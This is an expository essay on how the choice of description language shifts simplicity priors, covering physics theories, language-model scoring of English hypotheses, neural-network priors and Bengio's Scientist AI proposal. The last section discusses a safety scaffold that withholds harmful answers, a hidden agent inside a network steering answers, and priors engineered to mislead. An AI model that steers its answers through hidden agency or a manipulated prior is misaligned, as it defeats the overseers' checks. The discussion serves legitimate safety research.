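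The list of rules now serves as the description language, and its date can change which theory is favored. In 1900 the accepted rules included absolute time, Euclidean space and instantaneous gravity. Einstein's general relativity breaks four rules on that list, so the odds are 55 to 1 in favor of Newton. By 1915 special relativity had added new rules, including a maximum speed for all signals. Newton's theory of gravity breaks at least two of these, so the odds are at least 7 to 1 in favor of Einstein. The change of list shifts the odds by at least 8.7 bits.

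Jimenez and colleagues answer that the right list is always the most secure one currently available. They add that a rule belongs on the list for a force only if it has been tested on that force. They need this condition because of a counterexample from the 1950s, when physicists assumed that the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right, and the weak nuclear force turned out to break this rule. Jimenez and colleagues say the rule did not belong on the list for the weak force because nobody had tested it there. But nobody had tested special relativity's rules on gravity in 1915 either, so the same condition removes those rules from the list, and the preference for Einstein over Newton disappears.

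The result also depends on how one divides up the rules. In 1930 some nuclear decays seemed to lose energy. Niels Bohr was willing to give up exact conservation of energy, while Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carries the missing energy away. Jimenez and colleagues give odds of 20 to 1 for Pauli if conservation of energy, momentum and angular momentum count as separate rules, and 2.7 to 1 if only energy counts. Relativity treats energy and momentum as parts of one quantity, so one could also defend counting two rules, which gives odds of 7 to 1.

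Good data can quickly outweigh shifts of this size, but not in one of the historical cases, the choice between special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, because the two theories make the same predictions. Lorentz kept a true state of rest that no experiment could detect. The prior favors special relativity by 2.7 to 1 because this state of rest breaks the rule that all steady motion is equivalent. A defender of Lorentz could say that physicists had confirmed the rule only for what they can observe, and that Lorentz's theory agrees with it there. If the rule is reworded to cover only what can be observed, the prior gives the two theories even odds.

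## Hypotheses in natural language scored by a language model: length and tokenization

Many hypotheses are easier to state in English than as formulas, for example that a drug causes headaches or that a colleague wants a promotion. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can give any such sentence a probability, and therefore a length in bits. Some automated research systems already use a language model's confidence in English hypotheses to decide what to test next.

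### A sentence's probability as a description length

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. It calculates each token's probability from the text before it, and the probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The sentence's length in bits is therefore the sum of its tokens' lengths. For example, a token with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits.

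*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) also multiplies by the probability that the text ends at that point. This makes the probabilities of all complete texts add up to at most 1, as in a prefix code. A language model is therefore a description language whose codeword lengths come from its training text, much as operator weights in symbolic regression can come from a collection of equations.

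Suppose the same hypothesis can be worded in 12 tokens or in 20, and each token adds 3 bits. The two wordings take 36 and 60 bits, so a simplicity prior that halves the probability for each added bit favors the shorter one by a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million.

This does no harm if we add up the weights of the wordings, because the total is almost exactly the weight of the shorter one. It does matter if we write a single sentence for each hypothesis and compare their scores. A rival hypothesis of 15 tokens takes 45 bits, so it starts 9 bits behind the short wording (odds of 1 to 512) but 15 bits ahead of the long one (odds of about 33,000 to 1). The choice of wording therefore shifts the odds by 24 bits without changing either hypothesis.

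### Counting words

Some researchers have put a simplicity prior directly on English sentences. Earlier Bayesian models of how people learn concepts often represented hypotheses in something like a programming language. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) uses English instead, with hypotheses such as "prime numbers less than 30".

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) has a language model propose hypotheses and assigns each a prior based on its word count. For concepts about numbers, the prior is proportional to e^(−number of words), so each extra word lowers the log prior by 1.44 bits. For Zendo, a game where players try to discover a hidden rule, the prior is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the word count. Going from 12 words to 20 lowers the log prior by 11.5 bits under the first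 formula and 1.5 bits under the second.

A few examples can outweigh either penalty in these tasks. In the model of number concepts, the initial error rate for labels is 1 in 100. An example that fits one hypothesis but not its rival then favors that hypothesis by 6.6 bits, so two such examples outweigh the 11.5-bit penalty and four outweigh the 24-bit penalty.

The exponential formula does not give a valid code for all of English. Even in a language with only three words, the three one-word descriptions would each have a weight of 0.37, which adds up to more than 1. The formula works as a prior only because the language model generates a limited list of hypotheses, whose weights can be rescaled to sum to 1. The prior therefore depends on which hypotheses the model generates as well as how it words them.

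### Length, competition and familiarity

The words in a sentence also affect its language-model score in several ways that have little to do with how simple the hypothesis is.

Length still matters, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. A simplicity prior should penalize tokens that add assumptions. But "headaches are among the effects that this drug has on people" assumes no more than "this drug causes headaches", and its extra tokens lower the probability just as much as tokens that add assumptions.

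Different wordings of a claim also compete for a limited total probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. In one example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". Much of a model's probability goes to "bathtub", a good answer that is not among the options, which leaves less for "whirlpool bath".

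If a claim has 1,000 equally probable wordings, each wording has a thousandth of the claim's total probability, which makes its code length about 10 bits longer than the claim's. Comparing claims by one sentence each therefore favors a rival with only one usual wording by about 10 bits.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from unlisted strings cannot change a model's choice if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If those options have probabilities of 60 and 15 percent, for example, at most 25 percent is left for other strings, which is less than the gap of 45 points. This condition is useful for one-word answers but seldom for whole hypotheses. A sentence of 36 bits has a probability of about 1 in 69 billion, so nearly all the probability belongs to other strings.

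Familiar phrases also score better than unfamiliar ones of similar length. Holtzman and colleagues describe prompting GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to name the most populous nation in North America. The model scores "USA" above "Canada", but if "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", it scores "Canada" higher, even though the options mean the same thing as before. This effect resembles Goodman's entrenchment, applied to whole phrases. A hypothesis that people often put into words has an advantage over one that is too obvious to mention or too new to have a standard name.

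### When a word is not in the vocabulary

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the text reaches the model. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, it is a single token. Otherwise the tokenizer might split it into "he" and "llo". Lesci and colleagues prove that splitting a word doesn't change the probability a perfect model gives it, because the probabilities of the pieces multiply to the probability of the whole. But if an untrained model gives every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability, each token takes about 15 bits, so splitting a word in two adds about 15 bits to its length.

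Lesci and colleagues measured the effect in trained models by comparing pieces of text that barely made it into the tokenizer's vocabulary with pieces that barely missed it. Standard algorithms add one piece to the vocabulary at a time and stop at a size chosen in advance, so the pieces just before and just after the cutoff should closely resemble each other. A sudden drop in probability at the cutoff must therefore be due to the vocabulary. Comparing all words inside the vocabulary with all words outside it would mix this effect with that of word frequency, because the vocabulary favors common words.

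The study looked at a window of 5,000 pieces around the cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters, strings lost an average of 4.2 bits by falling just outside the vocabulary, which made them about 17 times less probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the loss was about 1.4 bits, a factor of 2.7. The effect was smaller in the larger models, but it differed little between models with 340 million and 850 million parameters. It grew during training after an early drop.

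These models were far smaller than current ones, so the loss in a current model could differ. If it were still 1.4 bits per term and the losses added up, a hypothesis with five technical terms just outside the vocabulary would be 7 bits longer than with a slightly larger vocabulary. The prior would then favor a rival hypothesis written in everyday words by an extra factor of 128.

Languages other than English often need more tokens to express the same content. Lesci and colleagues suggest that this may lower the probabilities of texts in those languages, although they trained their models mainly on English and did not test the suggestion. If they are right, translating a hypothesis from English could make it less probable even when the translation is perfect and equally familiar to its readers.

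### Dividing by length

A common correction divides a sentence's total bits by its number of tokens. In the example with 12 and 20 tokens, both wordings come to 3 bits per token, so they tie.

But the average doesn't penalize length, and it can reward padding. Suppose we add ten very predictable tokens, at half a bit each, to the 12-token wording. The total rises from 36 bits to 41, but the average falls from 3 bits to 1.9, so the padded sentence scores better. The same happens if the ten tokens add a second claim, although two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone. Averages also violate the Kraft inequality, because any number of sentences can have an average of 3 bits.

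Dividing a hypothesis's total bits by its length in bytes makes scores from different tokenizers easier to compare. But padding a hypothesis can still improve its score, and the score depends on the alphabet. In UTF-8, the most common text encoding, a Russian letter takes two bytes and an unaccented English letter takes one. If an English hypothesis and its Russian translation have the same number of letters and the same total number of bits, the Russian version gets about half as many bits per byte.

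### Subtracting the score without the question

Holtzman and colleagues proposed comparing an answer's score after the question with its score after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" takes 25 bits after the neutral phrase and 12 after the question, while "puddle" takes 12 and 10. The raw score favors "puddle" by 2 bits. But the question saves 13 bits on "whirlpool bath" and only 2 on "puddle", so the corrected score favors "whirlpool bath" by 11 bits.

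They tested this correction on a range of multiple-choice datasets. It was usually, but not always, the most accurate method, as these results for the largest GPT-3 model show.

| Task | Total score | Average per token | Score without the question subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% correct | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
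| ARC Easy (school science questions) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

On OpenBookQA, choosing the answer that scored best after the neutral phrase alone was right only 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four options. Wrong answers tended to have the more familiar wording, which helps explain why subtracting the neutral-phrase score worked so well.

Subtracting an answer's score without the question assumes that this score reflects only the answer's wording. That may be reasonable on a test, but it defeats the purpose of a simplicity prior. Holtzman and colleagues show that, for a fixed question, the corrected score ranks answers by how probable each one makes the question. If the question is the data and the answer is a hypothesis, this probability is the likelihood. The subtraction therefore removes the whole prior, including any preference for simple hypotheses,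 along with the effects of wording.

### Adding up tokenizations and paraphrases

Another approach is to add the probabilities of all the texts that express the same thing. The safest version adds only the tokenizations of a single string, which requires no judgment about meaning because the characters are identical. The word "hello" has four gaps between its letters, so a vocabulary with enough pieces allows 16 tokenizations. A tokenizer uses only one of them, but the model gives some probability to the others too. Lesci and colleagues define the probability of a string as the sum over all of them, which can be approximated efficiently. This sum probably does little to correct the loss they measured, because a model learns from only one tokenization of each word.

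Adding up the probabilities of paraphrases deals directly with the competition between them, but someone has to decide which sentences mean the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses an explicit map from phrases to states and adds the probabilities of the phrases assigned to each state. The map might assign two phrases to "urgent" and a third to "routine". The paper warns that these sums may still depend on the wording of the prompt, whereas the correct posterior depends only on the evidence.

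Few paraphrases are exact. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that they usually carry somewhat different information, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a language model to give them similar probabilities. "This drug causes headaches" and "this drug can cause headaches" might easily be grouped together, but the second is true if the drug gives even one patient a headache. A strict map from sentences to hypotheses leaves out genuine paraphrases, while a loose one counts the probability of weaker claims toward a hypothesis.

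Even a perfect sum would give the probability that a text makes a certain claim rather than the probability that the claim is true, and people make claims for many reasons besides their being true.

### The probability of an event and of its description

A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, but the probability that the next sentence of a document is "the coin landed heads" is tiny and depends on the document's style and subject. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes that an AI system compute the probabilities of events rather than of their descriptions.

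A system could score each statement by the probability that it is true. The probability that several statements are all true is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If these are 0.5 and 0.8, the probability that both statements are true is 0.4, however many words they contain. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must also add up to 1. Token scores don't follow this rule, since "the drug works" and "the drug does not work" are both very improbable as strings.

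The same paper distinguishes whether a statement is true from whether somebody would make it. A sentence such as "AI will never surpass humans" in the training data is evidence that someone wrote it, but its truth is unobserved. Bengio and colleagues rewrite contested sentences in their later design as "agent A asserts x". For each such assertion, the system must also consider "x is true" as a possible hidden explanation and give it a probability.

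This separation removes the effect of the statement's own wording, but not necessarily that of the theories' wording. The probability of an event is an average over theories, so it still depends on how they are worded if the prior on them depends on their length in natural language, as it might in the Scientist AI.

The nearest substitute with existing language models is to ask them whether a statement is true. One method, P(True), uses the probability that the model gives to the token "True" as its reply. Another asks the model to state a probability. The reply is short however long the hypothesis is, so a long hypothesis no longer loses 3 bits per token. But the hypothesis is still part of the prompt, so its wording can affect the reply.

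Stated probabilities are also too coarse for many priors. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models mostly state confidences between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of 5. The highest such value below 100 percent is 95 percent, which is odds of 19 to 1, or 4.2 bits. A model that answers this way can't express odds of a million to one, because the next value above 95 percent is 100 percent.

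### Testing whether rewording changes the answer

If a model's stated probabilities were about events, it would give two wordings of the same claim the same probability. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a confidence score that changes with the wording must depend on something other than the claim. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests, among other things, whether paraphrases get the same probability and whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

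*Beyond Calibration* (2026) applied the negation test to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. The gap between the sum and 1 was 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities from the first token of the reply, and 0.122 when they had the model write them out. For Jev, a system that outputs probabilities directly, the gap was 0.064.

These gaps are small compared with a shift of 24 bits. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.622, so the sum exceeds 1 by 0.122. The negation's probability then implies 0.378 for the claim, a shift of 0.7 bits. With a gap of 0.293, the shift is 1.9 bits. Asking the model whether a claim is true therefore seems to remove most of the length penalty, but it leaves an error that could matter when the evidence is weak.

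In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each model's answers fixed while changing the text before them. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which corrects for length. The score averaged 0.149 (about 2.7 bits per token) after the bare question and 0.732 (about 0.5 bits per token) after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

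The prompt also changed the ranking of the answers. A correct answer scored higher than a wrong one 57 percent of the time after the bare question, barely better than chance, and 76 percent of the time after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction, and moving the word "Answer:" made little difference. The prompt is therefore part of the description language, so anyone who reports a hypothesis's token score needs to report the prompt too.

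Kim and Kang also supplied answers of their own and asked the models to state a probability for each. The stated probability depended on how a correct answer was written and barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

Other methods hold up better under rewording, but this stability can be a misleading sign of quality. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (*Calibration Is Not Enough*, 2026) tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 language models, using reworded prompts and different answers to the same question. Most methods gave similar confidence to answers with the same meaning, but they also struggled to distinguish answers with different meanings.

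A simulation in the same paper included an estimator that scored each answer only by how easy the question was. Its scores were perfectly stable under paraphrase and almost perfectly calibrated, but they were identical for right and wrong answers to the same question. A prior that gave every hypothesis the same probability would also be stable under paraphrase but useless for choosing between hypotheses.

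Something similar may explain a puzzling result in *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), which compared models' predictions for sentences and their paraphrases. Models trained only to predict text changed their probabilities only slightly. Yet the correlation between the probabilities for different wordings was below 0.2 in every model except a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it was above 0.7. If a model gives all the options nearly equal probabilities, rewording can't change them much, but the small differences between them may be mostly noise.

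### The number game

Psychologists use the number game to study which hypotheses people favor. A player sees a few numbers from 1 to 100 that belong to a hidden concept, then judges which other numbers belong. After seeing 2 and 8, the player might think of even numbers, powers of two or numbers below 10.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compares people and language models using a Bayesian model of the game. The Bayesian model's hypotheses are mathematical rules, such as "even numbers", and all the intervals between two numbers. Its likelihood favors smaller concepts. The range contains 50 even numbers but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. If examples come at random from the concept, each power of two has a probability of 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers". Seeing 2 and 8 therefore favors "powers of two" by a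 factor of about 69, or 6.1 bits.

With this likelihood and the prior that falls by a factor of e for each word, rewording a hypothesis can change its odds substantially. "Powers of two" is one word longer than "even numbers", and after the examples 2 and 8 the odds in its favor are 26 to 1. "Numbers that are powers of two" is four words longer than "even numbers", which reduces the odds to 1.3 to 1. Two more powers of two as examples would raise the odds to 88 to 1 even with the longer wording.

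Bazigaran and Sohn found that people moved flexibly between rules and intervals, while language models relied more on mathematical rules. The models also needed more examples than people, who could generalize from just one. A model that fails to choose a concept may not know which numbers belong to it, so the failure does not always reveal a preference. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025), which uses cities as well as numbers in the game, therefore measures separately how well each model knows each concept.

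Description length in English could produce such a preference for rules. There are 5,050 possible intervals, so a code that treats them equally needs 12.3 bits to specify the endpoints, while a familiar rule such as "even numbers" has no endpoints. But this explanation is incomplete, since English speakers would face the same description lengths and still use intervals readily. One could test it with intervals that already have short names. If token length is responsible, models should choose "the teens" more readily than "the numbers from 23 to 29", although both intervals contain seven numbers.

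## Neural networks: architecture and parametrization as the description language

A neural network favors some functions over others before it has seen any data. A network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training usually starts from random weights. If we draw the weights at random many times and record which function the network computes each time, some functions come up far more often than others. These frequencies form a prior over functions, which we can convert into description lengths like any other prior.

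A neural network's description language is implicit in its architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections), the distribution of its random weights, and the way inputs are encoded as numbers.

### A network small enough to calculate

The smallest example is a single artificial neuron that reads two yes-or-no features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the two products and a third adjustable number, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose the two weights and the third number are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered on zero. The table gives the probability and description length of five rules under two ways of encoding "absent" and "present".

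| The neuron answers "yes" if | Encoded as 0 and 1 | Encoded as −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 27.7% (1.9 bits) | 10.8% (3.2 bits) |
| Feature 1 is present | 4.8% (4.4 bits) | 10.8% (3.2 bits) |
| Either feature is present | 4.2% (4.6 bits) | 4.4% (4.5 bits) |
| Both features are present | 1.5% (6.1 bits) | 4.4% (4.5 bits) |
| Exactly one feature is present | 0 | 0 |

The odds of "always" against "both" are 19 to 1 when the encoding uses 0 and 1, and about 2.5 to 1 when it uses −1 and 1, so the change of encoding lowers the log odds by 2.9 bits. The last rule is XOR, which a single neuron cannot compute under either encoding, though a network with a second layer can.

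### Changing the scale of the initial weights

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this kind of prior in a larger network. They used rules about seven yes-or-no features, which allow 128 cases, so each rule is a string of 128 answers and there are 2^128 possible rules. The network had 10 layers of 40 neurons, and they drew its weights at random 100 million times. They measured each rule's complexity by applying a Lempel-Ziv method, related to the compression in zip files, to its string of answers.

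When the weights came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a rule's probability. But the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit, so a random network was about equally likely to compute a rule of any complexity. Mingard and colleagues then raised the standard deviation to 8. The simplest rules were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average rule, an advantage of 83 bits. But this no longer offset the greater number of complex rules, so random networks mostly computed those.

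The change also affected what the networks learned. Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no mistakes on those cases, then tested them on the other 64. The networks that started with a standard deviation of 8 made many more errors when the true rule was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. In a related test with 100 training cases, 10,000 samples from the networks that started at 8 included no fitting rule with a complexity below about 70, and 10,000 from the other networks included none above it. Both kinds had the same architecture, which could express every rule, and differed only in the scale of their initial weights.

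The prior multiplied by the likelihood predicted the complexity of the trained networks' rules well, so training seems to act roughly like Bayesian updating from the prior that the random weights define.

These networks used tanh, an S-shaped function, in each neuron. With ReLU, a common alternative that replaces negative totals with zero, the scale of the weights hardly affected the prior, partly because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU network by the same positive number does not change the sign of its output, at least if the neurons add no constants.

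The measure of complexity also depends on a choice of language. The Lempel-Ziv method reads the 128 cases in a fixed order, in which "feature 1 is present" gives 64 noes followed by 64 yeses. If we shuffled the cases, this string would look random and its measured complexity would be high, but the network would be just as likely to compute the rule. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures. For networks that classify images, they used a different measure, based on the density of boundaries between categories. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) questions whether this kind of simplicity matches complexity defined in a logic.

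Mingard and colleagues suggest a possible connection with Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg doubts that this is useful, because any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's on some universal machine. He thinks the finding is better understood as identifying a particular preference, whose suitability has to be checked for each kind of data.

### What the network can read

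The description language also depends on which text a network can see. Yang and colleagues treat any assignment of lengths that satisfies the Kraft inequality as a description language, and use this to compare two ways a language model can reason. A chain-of-thought model writes its intermediate steps in one growing text and reads all of it before producing each token. A recursive model solves each subproblem in a new text and passes back only the answer.

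The tasks were nested expressions in arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, the successive results are 4, 6 and 7. Both models were six-layer transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and they trained on the same computations.

A chain-of-thought model can express the recursive model's rule with a slightly longer description, because picking out the current subproblem takes only a few extra layers and at most a constant multiple of the parameters. But it can also express rules that use text outside the current subproblem. These rules have no description in the recursive model's language, so their prior probability there is zero. Yang and colleagues prove that if such a rule fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem, it answers some training subproblem incorrectly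 when that subproblem appears alone.

Training used computations of up to 595 tokens. The table shows how often each model got the final answer right on new expressions.

| Length of the computation | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times the training limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
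| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

To find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one version, an intermediate value always equaled the final answer during training. When they broke this link, the chain-of-thought model answered with the intermediate value 92.7 percent of the time and was right 7.0 percent of the time, while the recursive model was right 87.3 percent of the time. Across six such tests, accuracy ranged from 0.3 to 14.7 percent for the chain-of-thought model and from 86.0 to 99.7 percent for the recursive model.

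The experiments measured accuracy, not the lengths of the rules the networks learned. The chain-of-thought model may have learned the shortcuts because they were shorter, as the theory suggests, or because training happened to find them sooner. The recursive model couldn't express the shortcuts, so its success is little evidence of which rules it favors among those it can express. Removing rules from the language helped here because the answer to a subproblem doesn't depend on the surrounding text. In symbolic regression, removing the sine operator hurts if the true law is a sine wave.

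### A low norm in which parametrization?

Large networks often have more weights than training examples, so many weight settings fit the data perfectly. These networks can even fit random labels, yet they usually predict well after training on real ones. A common explanation is that training favors settings with a low norm (a measure of the weights' overall size, such as the sum of their squares) and that low-norm functions are simple. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that such a function is simple only relative to a parametrization, a way of representing functions by weights.

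A model with two parameters shows the problem. Suppose the price of sending a parcel is a times its weight in kilograms plus b times its length in meters, and the only known parcel weighed 1 kilogram, was 1 meter long and cost $2. The solution with the smallest a² + b² is a = 1 and b = 1, so half the price is due to weight. If we measure length in centimeters, the smallest solution is about a = 0.0002 and b = 0.02, so nearly the whole price is due to length. For a 1-kilogram parcel with almost no length, the first solution predicts $1 and the second predicts almost nothing. Both fit the data perfectly, and changing the unit doesn't change which functions the model can represent.

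Classical learning theory connects simplicity with reliable prediction through a theorem about the capacity of a whole class of functions, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of individual functions. Anyone who explains a network's success by its low norm must therefore explain why a low norm is good in that particular parametrization. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the choice of language is part of the learner's built-in bias.

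Error bounds for individual rules support this conclusion. In one that Yang and colleagues use, a rule of L bits that fits n random examples has an error rate of at most (0.69L + 3)/n, with 95 percent confidence. With 100,000 examples, a 1,000-bit rule has an error rate of at most 0.7 percent. If the same rule takes 100,000 bits in another language, the limit is 69 percent. The bound is valid in any language chosen before seeing the data, but it is useful only if that language makes a good rule short.

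Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can run any program. As a function's Kolmogorov complexity K grows, the smallest norm of a network that computes it, suitably scaled and divided by K/log₂K, approaches 1. This holds for every reference machine, because switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which doesn't affect the ratio in the limit. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which machine's simplicity prior the network has.

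A program of a million bits is also still far from the limit. The formula gives a norm equivalent to about 50,000 of the smallest nonzero weights, but the construction in the proof uses about 375,000. For programs of a few hundred or a few thousand bits, the construction doesn't work. Musat adds that the result covers only the lowest-norm network for each function, which training may not find. Drawing weights independently at random also does not appear to reproduce the universal prior. In very large networks of this kind, either low-norm networks almost never occur or almost every network produces no output.

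### Do networks and data share one kind of simplicity?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that realistic data and neural networks share a bias toward low Kolmogorov complexity. They turned tables of data, such as flight delays, into images with one pixel for each column. Networks designed for photographs still learned to predict the labels, and error bounds based on compression accounted for most of the networks' success.

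The invariance theorem supports part of this view. Listing the labels of 60,000 images in ten categories takes about 199,000 bits. If a network shortens this list by even 10 percent, after counting the bits that describe the network, a constant of a few thousand bits can't cancel the saving. Data sets like this are far from random on any ordinary reference machine.

Goldblum and colleagues had GPT-2 models with random weights generate 10-bit strings, and simpler strings were exponentially more likely. The invariance theorem doesn't help with experiments this small, because its constant is typically over 100 bits even for compact languages, which is enough to put 10-bit strings in any order. The result therefore depends on the language used to measure simplicity, in which a string's complexity was the length of the block that it repeats. The string 0101010101 has a complexity of 2, while 0000011111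 has the maximum of 10, although "five zeros, then five ones" is a short description in English. The 128-bit strings used by Mingard and colleagues are about as long as the shortest interpreter in Tromp's collection.

In another test, GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. The formulas could use only addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position in the sequence. This is good evidence that GPT-3 favors sequences that are simple in that small language, but the result could be different if simplicity were measured in a language with other primitives.

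The preference for simple functions also depends on architecture. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites work by Teney and colleagues showing that most random settings of a network's weights produce functions with a level of complexity that is typical of the architecture and often low. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the same group later traced the preference for simple functions to ReLU and found that preference nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tabular data. This is compatible with the flight-delay result, since a network can predict much better than chance even if its preference is far from the best one. Ebtekar and colleagues, who favor the universal view, leave open whether networks prefer all short programs or only functions that small networks can compute.

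So the shared bias helps explain why networks can learn from real data at all. It gives much less reason to trust the rule a network learns when two rules both fit the data and differ in length by 50 bits.

### A second language alongside the written one

The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable and many other simplicity priors require too much computation, so a designer may train a network to approximate one. Ebtekar and colleagues mention that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network to approximate Solomonoff prediction, using data from random programs with a time limit. The explicitly specified language of those programs determines how often each kind of sequence appears in the training data. The network's architecture, initial weights and input encoding supply a second, unstated language, which influences the network's predictions wherever the training data don't determine them.

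Testing on familiar cases may not reveal this influence. Like the two models of Yang and colleagues, two networks that approximate the same written prior could pass the same tests and then differ on hypotheses longer than those they trained on.

A network can misjudge improbable hypotheses even within the training range. Suppose the written prior gives a hypothesis a probability of one in a million, but the network gives it one in a thousand. This error adds only about 0.0014 bits to the network's average log-loss on that question, so training does very little to correct it, even though the hypothesis now needs about 10 fewer bits of evidence to become credible.

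A designer can estimate how much the network's own description language matters by training several networks on the same written prior, with different architectures, initial scales and encodings, and comparing the odds they assign to the same hypotheses. Large differences would show that it matters, but agreement would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the networks might all share a bias, as ReLU networks seem to.

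## The Scientist AI proposal: how far the language could move its beliefs

The Scientist AI is a design for a system that would answer questions, including whether an action is dangerous, by weighing theories about the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work at LawZero, a nonprofit. A shift of a few bits in the odds between two theories could determine whether the system's safety check blocks an action. Neither of the two main papers specifies a description language, so one can calculate the size of the shift only for invented cases.

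### How the system would answer a question

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides the Scientist AI into a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes causal theories and weights each by its prior times its likelihood. The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It approximates the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by posterior probability, and keeps no memory from one question to the next.

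The paper presents this averaging as a safety measure. If two theories explain the data equally well but only one predicts that an action will cause harm, ordinary training can produce a network that relies entirely on the other theory, whereas an average takes both into account.

In the later design, Bengio and colleagues train a network called the Predictor to approximate Pₙ, the posterior given a prior P₀ and a fixed dataset Dₙ of n observations. A separate program, the Scaffold, determines whether to release an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Suppose the Predictor answers 55 percent. The Scaffold then queries the Predictor for the probability that releasing this number would lead to harm. If that probability is 30 percent, the Scaffold withholds the answer. Both percentages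 depend on P₀.

### One correct answer for each prior

Both papers call for every question to have a single correct probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains that if several answers satisfied the training objective equally well, a hidden agent inside the network could choose among them to influence the world. Bengio and colleagues therefore require an objective that is zero when the Predictor's answers match Pₙ exactly and positive otherwise.

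This makes the answer unique for a given prior and dataset. If the designers used a second language, P₀ would change, and the same data would lead to a different posterior. The training objective would still have a single minimum, but at the new posterior. Two Predictors trained with the two languages could answer the same question with 0.1 percent and 11 percent. Both would be honest in the paper's sense, because each answer would depend only on the prior, the class of models and the data. The person who writes the prior can therefore still change the answer, even though the network cannot.

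The 2026 guarantees do not cover a prior that someone engineered to steer the system toward harm. A language could also lead to bad estimates by accident. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether Pₙ adequately recognizes the relevant hazards.

A conditional probability is undefined if its condition has probability zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes rejecting questions with contradictory premises, and also those with extremely improbable ones. Which questions the second rule rejects depends on the description language. Suppose the system rejects any premise less probable than one in a billion, or about 2^−30. If a premise has a probability of 2^−25 under one language and 2^−35 under another, a system using the first language answers the question and a system using the second rejects it.

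The 2026 paper also defines consequence-invariance, a kind of neutrality between future outcomes. Roughly, if two possible futures can be swapped without changing the past or any prior probability, a Predictor with this property cannot favor either one. If another language makes one future twice as probable as the other, no such swap exists, and the definition does not constrain that pair. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition provides neutrality only "up to the evenness of the prior".

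### Ten extra bits

A theory might explain the data well and also contain a hidden agenda. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the simplicity prior makes such theories improbable, because adding an agent with goals takes extra bits. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" would divide a theory's prior by 1,024, and elaborate agentic behavior would probably take many more, according to the paper.

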